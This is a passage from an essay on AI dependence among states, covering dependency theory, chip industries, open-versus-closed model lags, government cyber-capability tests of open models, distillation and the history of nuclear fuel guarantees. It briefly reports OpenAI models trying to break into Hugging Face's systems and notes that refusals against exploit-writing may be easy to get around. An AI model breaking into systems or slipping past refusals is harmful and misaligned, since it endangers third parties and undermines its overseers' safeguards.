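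By Grieco's explanation, a state's dependence loosens when more independent suppliers can meet its needs and its officials can judge between them. By that measure, most dependent states today are closer to India in the 1960s than to India in 1978, because so few companies dominate AI chips and cloud services. Officials can learn to evaluate suppliers within a few years, but they cannot create new suppliers.

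### South Korea and Taiwan move up

South Korea and Taiwan are the hardest cases for dependency theory to explain. Both were poor in 1960, relied on American protection and sold heavily to the American market. By Frank's account, these ties should have held them back, but their companies became indispensable to the world's computer industry.

The South Korean government steered cheap credit to large family-controlled conglomerates, restricted imports of small computers during the 1980s and organised joint research on memory chips. Samsung licensed a memory design from the American company Micron in 1983 and then lost money for several years. It was also lucky that a 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan pushed up the price of Japanese memory chips just as it was expanding. By the early 1990s Samsung was the world's largest memory-chip maker.

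Taiwan's chip industry began with a public laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute. In 1976 the laboratory licensed an ageing chipmaking process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to RCA's plants to learn it. Its engineers helped found several companies, including TSMC in 1987. The government put up nearly half of TSMC's initial capital and the Dutch company Philips more than a quarter. TSMC made only chips that other companies had designed, so American designers could share their designs without creating a competitor.

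Both policies had costs, but ordinary computer users bore less of them than in Brazil. South Korean households paid more for protected electronics, and savers subsidised the conglomerates through low interest rates. Taiwanese taxpayers carried much of the early risk. But the chip companies sold mainly abroad, so unlike Brazilian computer makers, they could not survive with products three years behind. Evans compared the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea in a later book, *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), and gave much of the credit to officials who worked closely with companies but were independent enough to discipline them.

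The AI boom has widened the gap between suppliers that are hard to replace and those that are not. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* tracks trade in servers, graphics processors and their parts. In early 2022 Mexico and Taiwan exported about equal amounts of these goods to the United States. By the second quarter of 2025 Taiwan's exports had grown almost sevenfold, while Mexico's and Vietnam's had a little more than doubled. The customs categories include goods unrelated to AI, and export values do not measure how much income stays in the exporting country. Mexico's gain may therefore be smaller than it looks if its factories mostly assemble imported parts.

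Defenders of dependency theory reply that the Cold War made these cases exceptional. The United States gave both countries aid and tolerated their protected markets because it wanted strong allies against communism. Both had also carried out land reform, and South Korea preferred foreign loans to foreign ownership. These points are true and help explain why so few other countries followed. But in making them, the defenders concede the main point against Frank, since close ties to the leading power helped both countries rise.

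The route is harder to follow now. When Samsung and TSMC entered the industry, a latecomer could license an older process and still find buyers, and a new chip factory cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A leading-edge factory now costs well over ten billion. Taiwan's success also did not end its dependence, since TSMC still needs Dutch lithography machines, American design software and American customers. But those customers also need TSMC, which gives Taiwan a bargaining position that Brazil never had.

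### Digital colonialism and the terms of trade in AI

Some recent writers have returned to the language of empire. Michael Kwet (2019) uses "digital colonialism" for American companies' control of the hardware, software and networks that other countries rely on. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), use "data colonialism" for turning people's lives into raw material everywhere, including in rich countries. The comparison captures the one-sided terms on which users hand over data. But colonial powers ruled by force, whereas a government can end a cloud contract, though perhaps at great expense. A country also still has its data after a foreign company collects it, so a government that wants to train its own model has lost less than a colony whose silver mines were emptied.

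The evidence about labour is firmer. Companies send data work, such as labelling images or rating a model's answers, to poorer countries, while better-paid work such as product design stays mostly in rich ones, according to *Where does AI come from?* (2025). That paper also cites research on how lead firms keep contractors from moving into more valuable work. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) applies dependency theory directly and concludes that such suppliers are often too subordinate to claim much of the value they help create. They may also draw workers and resources away from other parts of the local economy. In this respect, data work looks more like Mexican server assembly than Taiwanese chipmaking.

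Aid can also create dependence. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) discusses a $200 million partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026. The partnership offers grants, technical support and credits for Anthropic's models to health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries. A clinic that builds its records around one company's model may find it costly to leave when the credits run out. The paper suggests funding independent evaluation and open testing tools that work with any model, which would make switching later cheaper.

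The most exact restatement of the old thesis comes from Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. They ask when an innovation that makes the world richer makes a poor country poorer. In their simplest model, rich countries combine skilled labour L with natural resources N, which a poor country exports, to produce

Y = LᵞN¹⁻ᵞ.

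The exporter receives the share 1 − γ of world output Y. An innovation that lets producers replace some resources with skilled labour raises γ. Producers adopt it only if resources are scarce relative to skilled labour, and adoption raises output. The exporter then gets a smaller share of a larger total, and its income falls unless the ratio of resources to skilled labour, N/L, is below e^(−1/(1−γ)).

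If, for illustration, L is 1, N is 0.5 and γ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, world output grows by about 7% but the exporter's income falls by 14%. If N were 0.05, below the threshold of about 0.14, the same innovation would raise the exporter's income by 8%. Korinek and Stiglitz get a similar result for countries that export goods made with cheap labour, when machines take over some of the work. If capital and labour are the only inputs, investors eventually accumulate enough extra capital to push wages up again. But if production also needs scarce land or minerals, their owners can take the gains and leave workers worse off even in the long run.

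In the model, losses can fall on whole countries because a government can tax the winners from automation at home to compensate the losers, but it cannot tax winners in California. Korinek and Stiglitz add that a firm able to serve the whole world with one AI system can collect monopoly profits. They warn of "superstar countries" that take most of these gains. They doubt that other countries could make up for the lost income by selling data, partly because future models may need less data. They thought China might be among the winners.

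Their result depends on what AI replaces. In 2021 they judged that AI would probably reduce overall demand for energy and natural resources, though they noted that data centres use a lot of electricity. They expected exporters of oil and exporters of rare earths to fare very differently. The AI boom since then has increased demand for some resources, so exporters of copper or gas may gain even as exporters of cheap office work lose.

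### Which version survives

The development economist Sanjaya Lall argued in 1975 that if dependence causes underdevelopment, it should have features that only underdeveloped economies share. Yet he noted that, by the usual measures, Canada and Belgium relied more on foreign investment than India or Pakistan did. The theory has the same problem with compute, since the Netherlands and Canada rent most of their cloud services from American companies and nobody expects this to make them poor. Bill Warren, a Marxist, went further in *Imperialism: Pioneer of Capitalism* (1980) and argued that foreign capital was industrialising the poor countries.

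Cardoso had already given most of the answer by treating dependence as a situation to study case by case, with different results in different countries. That makes the theory more accurate but also harder to refute, because almost any outcome can count as some form of dependent development. Singer also conceded, in a later article for UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, that replacing imports with local products had often done worse than industrialising for export, though he thought a weak world economy could make import replacement worth considering again.

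Others object that the leaders are dependent too, since no state controls the whole supply chain. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, therefore recommend that states choose which dependencies to accept. This is good advice for India, which has money, engineers and a large market, but it is less useful to a compute-poor state (one with little or no advanced compute on its territory), which may have nothing its suppliers would miss.

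South Korea and Taiwan contradict Frank's version of dependency theory. The Prebisch-Singer thesis still holds in the narrower form that Korinek and Stiglitz gave it, as a risk for countries whose exports AI can replace. The version of Cardoso, Faletto and Evans fits the computer industries best, if it allows for the rare country that moves up. It predicts that many states will host data centres that bring them rent, tax revenue and well-paid jobs, while foreign companies decide what the machines run and when to replace them.

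Dependency theory also explains why governments may accept those terms. A state fund that owns part of a data centre, the construction and power companies that supply it, and the engineers who run it all benefit from the foreign partner's presence. They will tend to oppose a policy that puts the next shipment of chips at risk, even if it would give their country more control. Cardoso and Faletto (1979) write in *Capitalist Development and the State* that the larger Latin American countries exploited rivalries among the powers to win some freedom to set their own policies, but remained dependent. A government that plays American and Chinese suppliers against each other could likewise get better prices and more choice but remain dependent, with no technology that either side needs.

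## The case that the advantage will fade as capability spreads

Those who expect the ranking of states to fade think the gap between open and closed AI models is too short to support a hierarchy. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models, which customers can reach only through a service the developer controls. By comparison, Brazil's protected computer makers sold machines three to five years behind foreign ones. Proponents of this view also argue that any given capability gets cheaper each year, that nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, and that countries gain more from using a technology widely than from inventing it.

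### Inventing a technology and using it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that states gain more from general-purpose technologies such as electricity than from being first in a new industry and collecting the profits until others catch up, which is the usual explanation for their rise. General-purpose technologies raise productivity in many industries at once, but the gains take decades to arrive because firms have to reorganise their work. The gains go to the country that adopts the technology most widely, and wide adoption depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors.

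In Ding's account of three industrial revolutions, Britain's early lead owed more to mechanics who could adapt iron machinery to many trades than to its cotton mills. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japan dominated memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding thinks Japan failed to do so because American firms used computers in more industries and could hire more software engineers. If AI follows the same pattern, a dependent state with good technical colleges could gain more from it than a state with bigger data centres.

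However, the countries in these cases were all industrial powers already. An American factory in 1900 also owned its machine tools, so a foreign supplier could not switch them off as it can a cloud service. Drawing on two centuries of data, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) finds that new technologies now reach poor countries with a shorter delay than they used to, but that rich countries' lead in how intensively they use them has grown. It attributes 80% of the divergence in incomes since 1820 to these changes. AI could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor countries even if it reached all of them within months.

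Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but to transform societies only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. The essay builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. If the essay is right, a state that gets a model six months late may lose little, because its hospitals and ministries would have needed years to reorganise around it anyway.

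This argument works less well for hacking, since an attacker needs no clinical trial and little reorganisation. It would also fail if AI could do most AI research, because the leader's advantage in capability might then grow faster than any institution could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously but see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks that are easy to check and how well it does on open-ended ones. They had frontier AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers.

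### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) analysed more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). Ten thousand H100 chips would take about four years to train a model on the scale of Grok 4. If the trend continued for five years, the same chips could then train an equally good model in about eight days.

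A state with few chips may benefit less from better algorithms than the usual estimate implies. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, experimented with small models and surveyed other studies. They could trace less than a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency at small scale between 2012 and 2023, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run.

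Trained models are also getting cheaper to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares prices for tasks that an open and a closed model of similar ability both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June, cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for a closed model released five months earlier. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to the compute used.

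Capability also moves onto smaller machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa diagnosing cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. No foreign government can take the model away from them, but AISI points out that this permanence also makes open release risky, because anyone can remove a model's safeguards and the developer can never restore them.

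### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. It measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

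The lag has not declined steadily. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on a related index and projected that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka counted a lag of 93 days. Dborin did not trust the forecast, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

Mozilla estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones using METR's data on how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It found that open models were 4.4 months behind, while the task length that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model manages twelve-hour tasks, the best open one manages about seven-hour tasks.

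*How far behind are open models?* found that open models had a longer lag on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, than on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to how useful a model is.

| Test | Source | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
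| General index, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | Epoch AI | 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

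The gap between open and closed models may be larger in ordinary work than on any of these tests. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research reports and building data tools (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, but open models struggled even with those.

### Kimi K3 and the gap in hacking

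*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. In one test, they gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' programs in Google's Chrome browser, and asked it to turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

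The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not see the same performance. The network had no defenders and no alarm that could stop an attack.

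A month before these results, Uren (2026) wrote that open models had caught up with the frontier in hacking. The July tests contradicted that, but the Chinese company Zhipu soon released a stronger open model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that it could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier.

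Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's cybersecurity index gives a similar result. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between closed OpenAI models from March and April, while the best closed models had reached 171. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model did about as well on three harder simulated networks as a closed model released in June. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. Open models are getting much better at hacking, but closed models are improving about as fast.

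### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap implies

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If only compute mattered, that gap would put China a little over two years behind at 2.5-fold annual growth. But the lags in the table are three to ten months.

Shared methods could account for much of the difference. Developers publish papers, researchers change employers, and rivals learn a good deal just from seeing that an idea works. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length. DeepSeek published its own method with the open model R1 in January 2025, and Raschka estimates that R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at release. If every improvement in training spread freely, MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates would imply a lag of seven to eight months at the present ratio. That is close to the results for hacking and private benchmarks,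 but more than twice Raschka's three months.

Distillation could shorten the lag further. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. This spares the developer much of the trial and error that produced the stronger model's skills. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange held 5,000 tokens, a model originally trained on 10 trillion tokens could train on all of them with less than 1% of the compute its original training took.

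It is hard to tell how much of the catching up is due to distillation. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results at writing exploits. American models often refuse such requests, so a company training on their answers would collect few examples. But Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks soon afterwards, so either Zhipu had found another way to train that skill or the refusals were easy to get around.

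Chinese developers may also devote a larger share of their compute to a few training runs than American developers, who use much of theirs to serve customers. Suppose American developers put a tenth of their country's compute into their largest run and Chinese developers put half of theirs into one (both shares are invented). The Chinese run would then have about 70% as much compute as the American one, and compute alone would imply a lag of five months. This would leave Chinese developers with less compute for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which fits this explanation, though lower prices would also reduce revenue.

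Finally, the real lag may be longer than it appears. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. If a company used each new model internally for three months before selling it, the real lag would be double Raschka's figure.

If distillation is the main reason the lag is short, American companies could lengthen it by withholding their best models or detecting the accounts that copy them. They could do much less about published methods, and nothing about how Chinese firms divide their own compute.

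### Limits of a downloaded model

A state needs compute to use a model as well as to train one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, a government would need at least 18 H100s to hold a single copy in memory. Serving many people takes far more. If a million public employees each used 100,000 tokens a day on a model with 100 billion parameters, their use would require 2 × 10²² operations a day, which would keep nearly 600 H100s busy around the clock. If each employee instead ran AI agents that used 10 million tokens a day, the government would need about 58,000 H100s. Agents use tokens very quickly, and UK AISI and CAISI allowed up to 100 million for each attempt on the simulated network.

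As models spread, a state's rank may come to depend less on which model it has and more on how many copies it can run. Falling prices help everyone, but a state with a hundred times the compute can still test a hundred times as many drug candidates or search that much more software for flaws. The most valuable work may also stay with closed models. Interconnects AI argues that these models keep making new tasks possible, while open models cut the cost of tasks AI can already do.

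In cyber defence, even a few months' lead can matter. Anthropic's partners used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model, according to Fasano and colleagues. People abroad benefited if they used the same software and installed the updates. But tax software that a dependent state had written for itself was not protected in this way unless the state also had access to the model.

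Open models give defenders less time to repair security flaws. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders can use open models too, as the AI company Hugging Face did in July 2026 when OpenAI's models tried to break into its systems. But a defender gains more from a head start, because a defender has to find and repair many flaws while an attacker needs only one.

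Dependent states also rely on continued releases of open models, which come mostly from China. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of key open models, and nine of the ten entries between January 2025 and August 2026 are Chinese. Beijing could forbid further releases, or the companies could stop once they had enough paying customers. The companies already decide what a release contains. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights.

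At present, losing Chinese releases would put dependent states about three months further behind, the difference between Kimi's lag of 93 days and Ergo's of 177. If American releases stopped too, states would keep the models they had downloaded, but after a year their lag would be a year longer. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open models are both more capable and more politically exposed than is commonly assumed.

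### What would decide the matter

The next two years could provide a test, because China's supply of chips may fall further behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. If capability depends mainly on compute, the lag of the best open models should grow towards two years or more. If the lag stays under a year while the compute gap widens, methods must be spreading fast enough to make up for the missing chips.

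To measure the lag, evaluators would need private questions and the date each closed model was finished, not only the date it went on sale. They would also have to see whether the lag jumps if American companies succeed in blocking distillation. If it did, the short lags of 2026 would have depended on the leading companies' willingness to sell their best models.

Ding's argument concerns what countries do with a technology once they have it, so even a short lag would not confirm it. To test it, economists would need to compare dependent states with similar technical skills but very different amounts of compute. If productivity grew as fast in the states with little compute as in those with a lot, a low rank in compute would do little economic harm. If it grew faster in the states with more compute, even though everyone could download the same models, the advantage would have moved from building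 AI to running it.

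## The case for guaranteed supply: what happened with nuclear fuel

A state that cannot produce something vital can still be safe if its supplier cannot exploit that dependence. With a dependable replacement supply, the state would be, in Keohane and Nye's terms, sensitive to a sudden disruption but not vulnerable to a long one. By this argument, states could tolerate depending on foreign computing power even if they never closed the gap. They would need a supply assurance, an arrangement that promises continued supply if the usual supplier stops for political reasons.

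A promise of guaranteed supply is hard to make credible because the supplier's government can change its mind. Neff and Jacoby (1979), in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, separated market risks, such as strikes and price swings, from sovereign risks, which arise when a government changes the political conditions of trade. Buyers and sellers can share market risks by contract, but their contract can't protect the buyer if a government overrides it. Governments have been trying to guarantee supplies of nuclear fuel for half a century, though how far the lessons of uranium apply to chips is a separate question.

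### Enrichment and the treaty bargain

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 3.5% and weapons usually about 93%, according to *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the world's nuclear inspectorate. Enrichment raises the share. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and operators pass the gas near the centre, which is slightly richer in uranium-235, to the next machine. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also produce weapons material if operators continue the process.

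Most of the effort in enriching uranium comes at the start. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). If a plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 226 kilograms of natural uranium and 200 SWU. Making it from reactor fuel takes about 33 kilograms of fuel and 56 SWU, if the waste is as rich as natural uranium. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 100,000 SWU a year, according to a 1975 report on enrichment contracts by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress. A plant that can fuel one such reactor could therefore make about 500 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for nearly twenty bombs by the IAEA's standard of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb.

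The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, was meant to separate peaceful from military uses of nuclear technology. States without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear activities, under rules known as safeguards. In return, all parties promised to share technology for peaceful uses. The five states that had tested weapons before 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Article IV calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right" and makes no exception for enrichment.

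This allowed a state to build an enrichment plant legally, then leave the treaty on three months' notice and keep the plant. The main suppliers therefore wanted other states to buy fuel instead of building plants. A state that agreed would give up more than the treaty required and would depend on the suppliers to keep selling.

### The American halt of 1974

The United States had built three enrichment plants for its weapons programme, which had spare capacity by the 1950s. It sold fuel abroad under bilateral agreements and was still the only large exporter in 1974. At the American price of about $42 per separative work unit (SWU), a year's enrichment for a 1,000-megawatt reactor cost some $4 million, while a new plant would cost an estimated $3 billion. A country with a few reactors had no economic reason to build its own enrichment plant.

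In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the US uranium enrichment plants, began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery and to commit to at least ten years of fuel. Utilities hurried to sign before a deadline of 30 June 1974. The General Accounting Office (GAO) reported that the plants could supply at most 320,000 megawatts of reactor capacity, but signed and pending contracts had reached 364,000 megawatts. The AEC stopped signing contracts on 9 June.

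Until then the AEC had served foreign and American customers in the order they applied. Under that rule, Japan would have received 25 of the 27 standard contracts it wanted, and western Europe would have received only one of its 33. After consulting the State Department, the AEC moved five contracts from Japan to France, West Germany and Spain, and a sixth to Puerto Rico. During the suspension it also signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran, because President Nixon had promised them fuel.

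In August the AEC gave standard contracts to all 15 waiting American customers and 33 foreign ones. It offered the other 45 foreign customers contracts that would take effect only if American regulators let utilities reuse plutonium as fuel. Nixon promised to supply these customers regardless of what the regulators decided, but the AEC accepted no further orders.

No customer lost fuel under an existing contract, and the halt should not have been a surprise. The AEC had told Congress in July 1973 that it would reach its limit the following year, according to an AEC statement in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Most of the disappointed customers turned out not to need the fuel, or found another way to get it. Neff and Jacoby report that buyers later cancelled all but two of the 27 conditional contracts signed, some because they had taken over another customer's standard contract.

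The halt still damaged trust in the United States as a supplier. Some foreign reactor makers suspected Washington of trying to tie up customers before European plants could compete. Neff and Jacoby thought the government was more likely trying to hand enrichment to private industry and plan capacity further ahead. But no private company had yet committed to building a plant, so foreign utilities could not tell when the United States would sell again.

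### New terms for old customers

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. France and West Germany were also arranging to sell other countries plants that could make weapons material. Canada responded by demanding stricter terms on contracts it had already signed. In 1977 it stopped uranium shipments to Japan and to the countries of Euratom, the European nuclear community, until they reached new agreements. Power stations in these countries kept running because they held large stocks and fuel takes years to pass from mine to reactor.

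In 1978 the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required customers to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities, not just those that used American fuel. The Act also required customers to get American consent before reprocessing the fuel to extract plutonium. Congress ordered the government to renegotiate most of its 22 existing agreements, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)*.

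The hardest case was Tarapur, an American-built power station north of Bombay. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States would supply all the station's enriched uranium for thirty years, and India would use no other supplier. India had never joined the NPT and refused to open its other nuclear plants to inspection. In *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (Parliament of India, 1981), the foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, argued that an American law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement with the force of a treaty.

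Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Parliament of India (1978) that even before the law passed, a shipment due in September 1977 had been held up while Congress debated the bill. President Carter had promised the fuel in a speech to the same parliament in January 1978, but the independent regulator that licensed exports did not approve it in time. In June 1980 Carter overruled the regulator and approved two more shipments. His officials argued that ending supply would also be risky for the United States, because India would then consider itself free of its own promises and might extract plutonium from the American fuel it had already used.

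By April 1981 only one of the two shipments had arrived. American negotiators told India that under US law it could not expect more fuel, and suggested ending the agreement amicably. France replaced the United States as supplier in 1983, under the same agreement. France stopped supplying fuel when the agreement ended in 1993, and some Indian officials saw this as pressure to join the NPT, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). China and Russia later supplied fuel.

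India could resist because the dispute put only one power station at risk. Its other power reactors had a different design and needed no enriched uranium. India never joined the NPT, but in 2006 Congress allowed the president to exempt it from several of the usual export conditions, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains. Smaller customers had less room to resist. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting states, adopted full-scope safeguards as a common condition in 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1978 Nuclear Nonproliferation Act*. After that, a state that objected to the American terms would find much the same terms elsewhere.

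### How much the shocks changed

European states began setting up their own enrichment companies years before the American halt in 1974, so they were not simply reacting to an unreliable supplier. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in 1970, and a French-led group chartered Eurodif in 1972. European utilities also began to buy enrichment from the Soviet Union in 1970. In February 1974, four months before the halt, the British government told Parliament that the Urenco states had approached France about expanding capacity together (Hansard 1974).

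The Europeans were reacting to the American monopoly itself. They were starting to sell reactors abroad and did not want to depend on a competitor for the fuel. In 1971 the United States offered to share enrichment technology in a multilateral plant, but it insisted on protecting its own sales and seemed likely to gain more technical knowledge than it shared. Neff and Jacoby think the offer mostly confirmed European suspicions.

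European utilities were so confident of the new plants that in March 1974 they showed little interest in American contracts. But by the end of June they had submitted 33 requests, partly because the oil crisis had made them want more reactors and partly because Urenco looked likely to be late. The requests suggest that they still wanted American fuel as a fallback, and the halt made that fuel harder to get.

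The 1978 law pushed the Europeans further away. In 1979 staff at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, warned that Europeans saw US policy as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive" and might rely more on their own suppliers. The shocks seem to have helped the new plants find customers, but they did not lead to the founding of Urenco or Eurodif. The effect of the shocks is also hard to separate from that of the oil crisis, which raised demand for nuclear power everywhere at the same time.

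The two companies gave their members different kinds of security. Urenco's partners shared centrifuge technology and eventually had plants in all three countries. Eurodif had one plant, in France, and only France held the key technology. Its other members (Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran) paid for a share of the plant and received the same share of its output. This made their supply more certain but also obliged them to take the uranium. Italy, which had a 23% share, cut back its reactor plans and then had to pay for uranium it could not use.

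Urenco's technology also spread beyond its partners. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold them to Iran, Libya and North Korea. By 2004 thirteen countries had enrichment plants.

Iran's stake in Eurodif became its best-known argument for building its own enrichment plant. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government acquired an indirect share of about 10% and lent $1 billion towards the Eurodif plant. After the revolution of 1979, the new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme and stopped paying. It later asked for uranium, France refused, and the two governments argued over the money until a settlement in 1991. Iran got most of its investment back, according to the IAEA's experts, but no enriched uranium. It also received none under its provisional American contracts of 1974,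 because they depended on a new nuclear agreement that never took effect.

Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that foreign promises are worthless. Iran has a real grievance, but it withdrew first, and it began secret work on centrifuges in 1985, while still negotiating. The episode still shows that owning part of a foreign plant gives a state little protection once it falls out with the host government.

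### The guarantees that followed

In the 1970s and 1980s governments tried several times to agree on international fuel centres or guarantees. According to the IAEA's experts, these attempts failed mainly because governments could not agree on the promises a state would have to make to take part. IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei returned to the idea in September 2003, after inspectors had found secret nuclear work in several countries. In June 2004 he appointed experts from 26 countries, who published their report in February 2005 as INFCIRC/640.

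Proposals to guarantee nuclear fuel supply described three levels of guarantee. Enrichment companies could promise to replace one another's deliveries, groups of governments could buy guaranteed capacity, or the IAEA could act as guarantor. The IAEA might hold uranium itself or, more likely, arrange for supplier states to deliver it. It would step in only if a contract had broken down for non-commercial reasons. To qualify, a state would probably have to forgo its own enrichment and reprocessing and accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member states sit, would have to approve any guarantee.

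The report set out options, including joint ownership of plants on the model of Urenco and Eurodif. It was only a set of proposals, so it had no budget and created no stock, but it led to two reserves of enriched uranium.

| | Angarsk reserve | IAEA fuel bank |
|---|---|---|
| Place and opening | Russia, December 2010 | Kazakhstan, August 2017; stocked by the end of 2019 |
| Size | 120 tonnes, enough to load two reactors | Up to 90 tonnes, about one full core for a 1,000-megawatt reactor |
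| Cost | Stock valued at $190 million to over $300 million in 2010 | $150 million, including running costs to about 2036 |
| Who paid | Russia | Governments and a private foundation |
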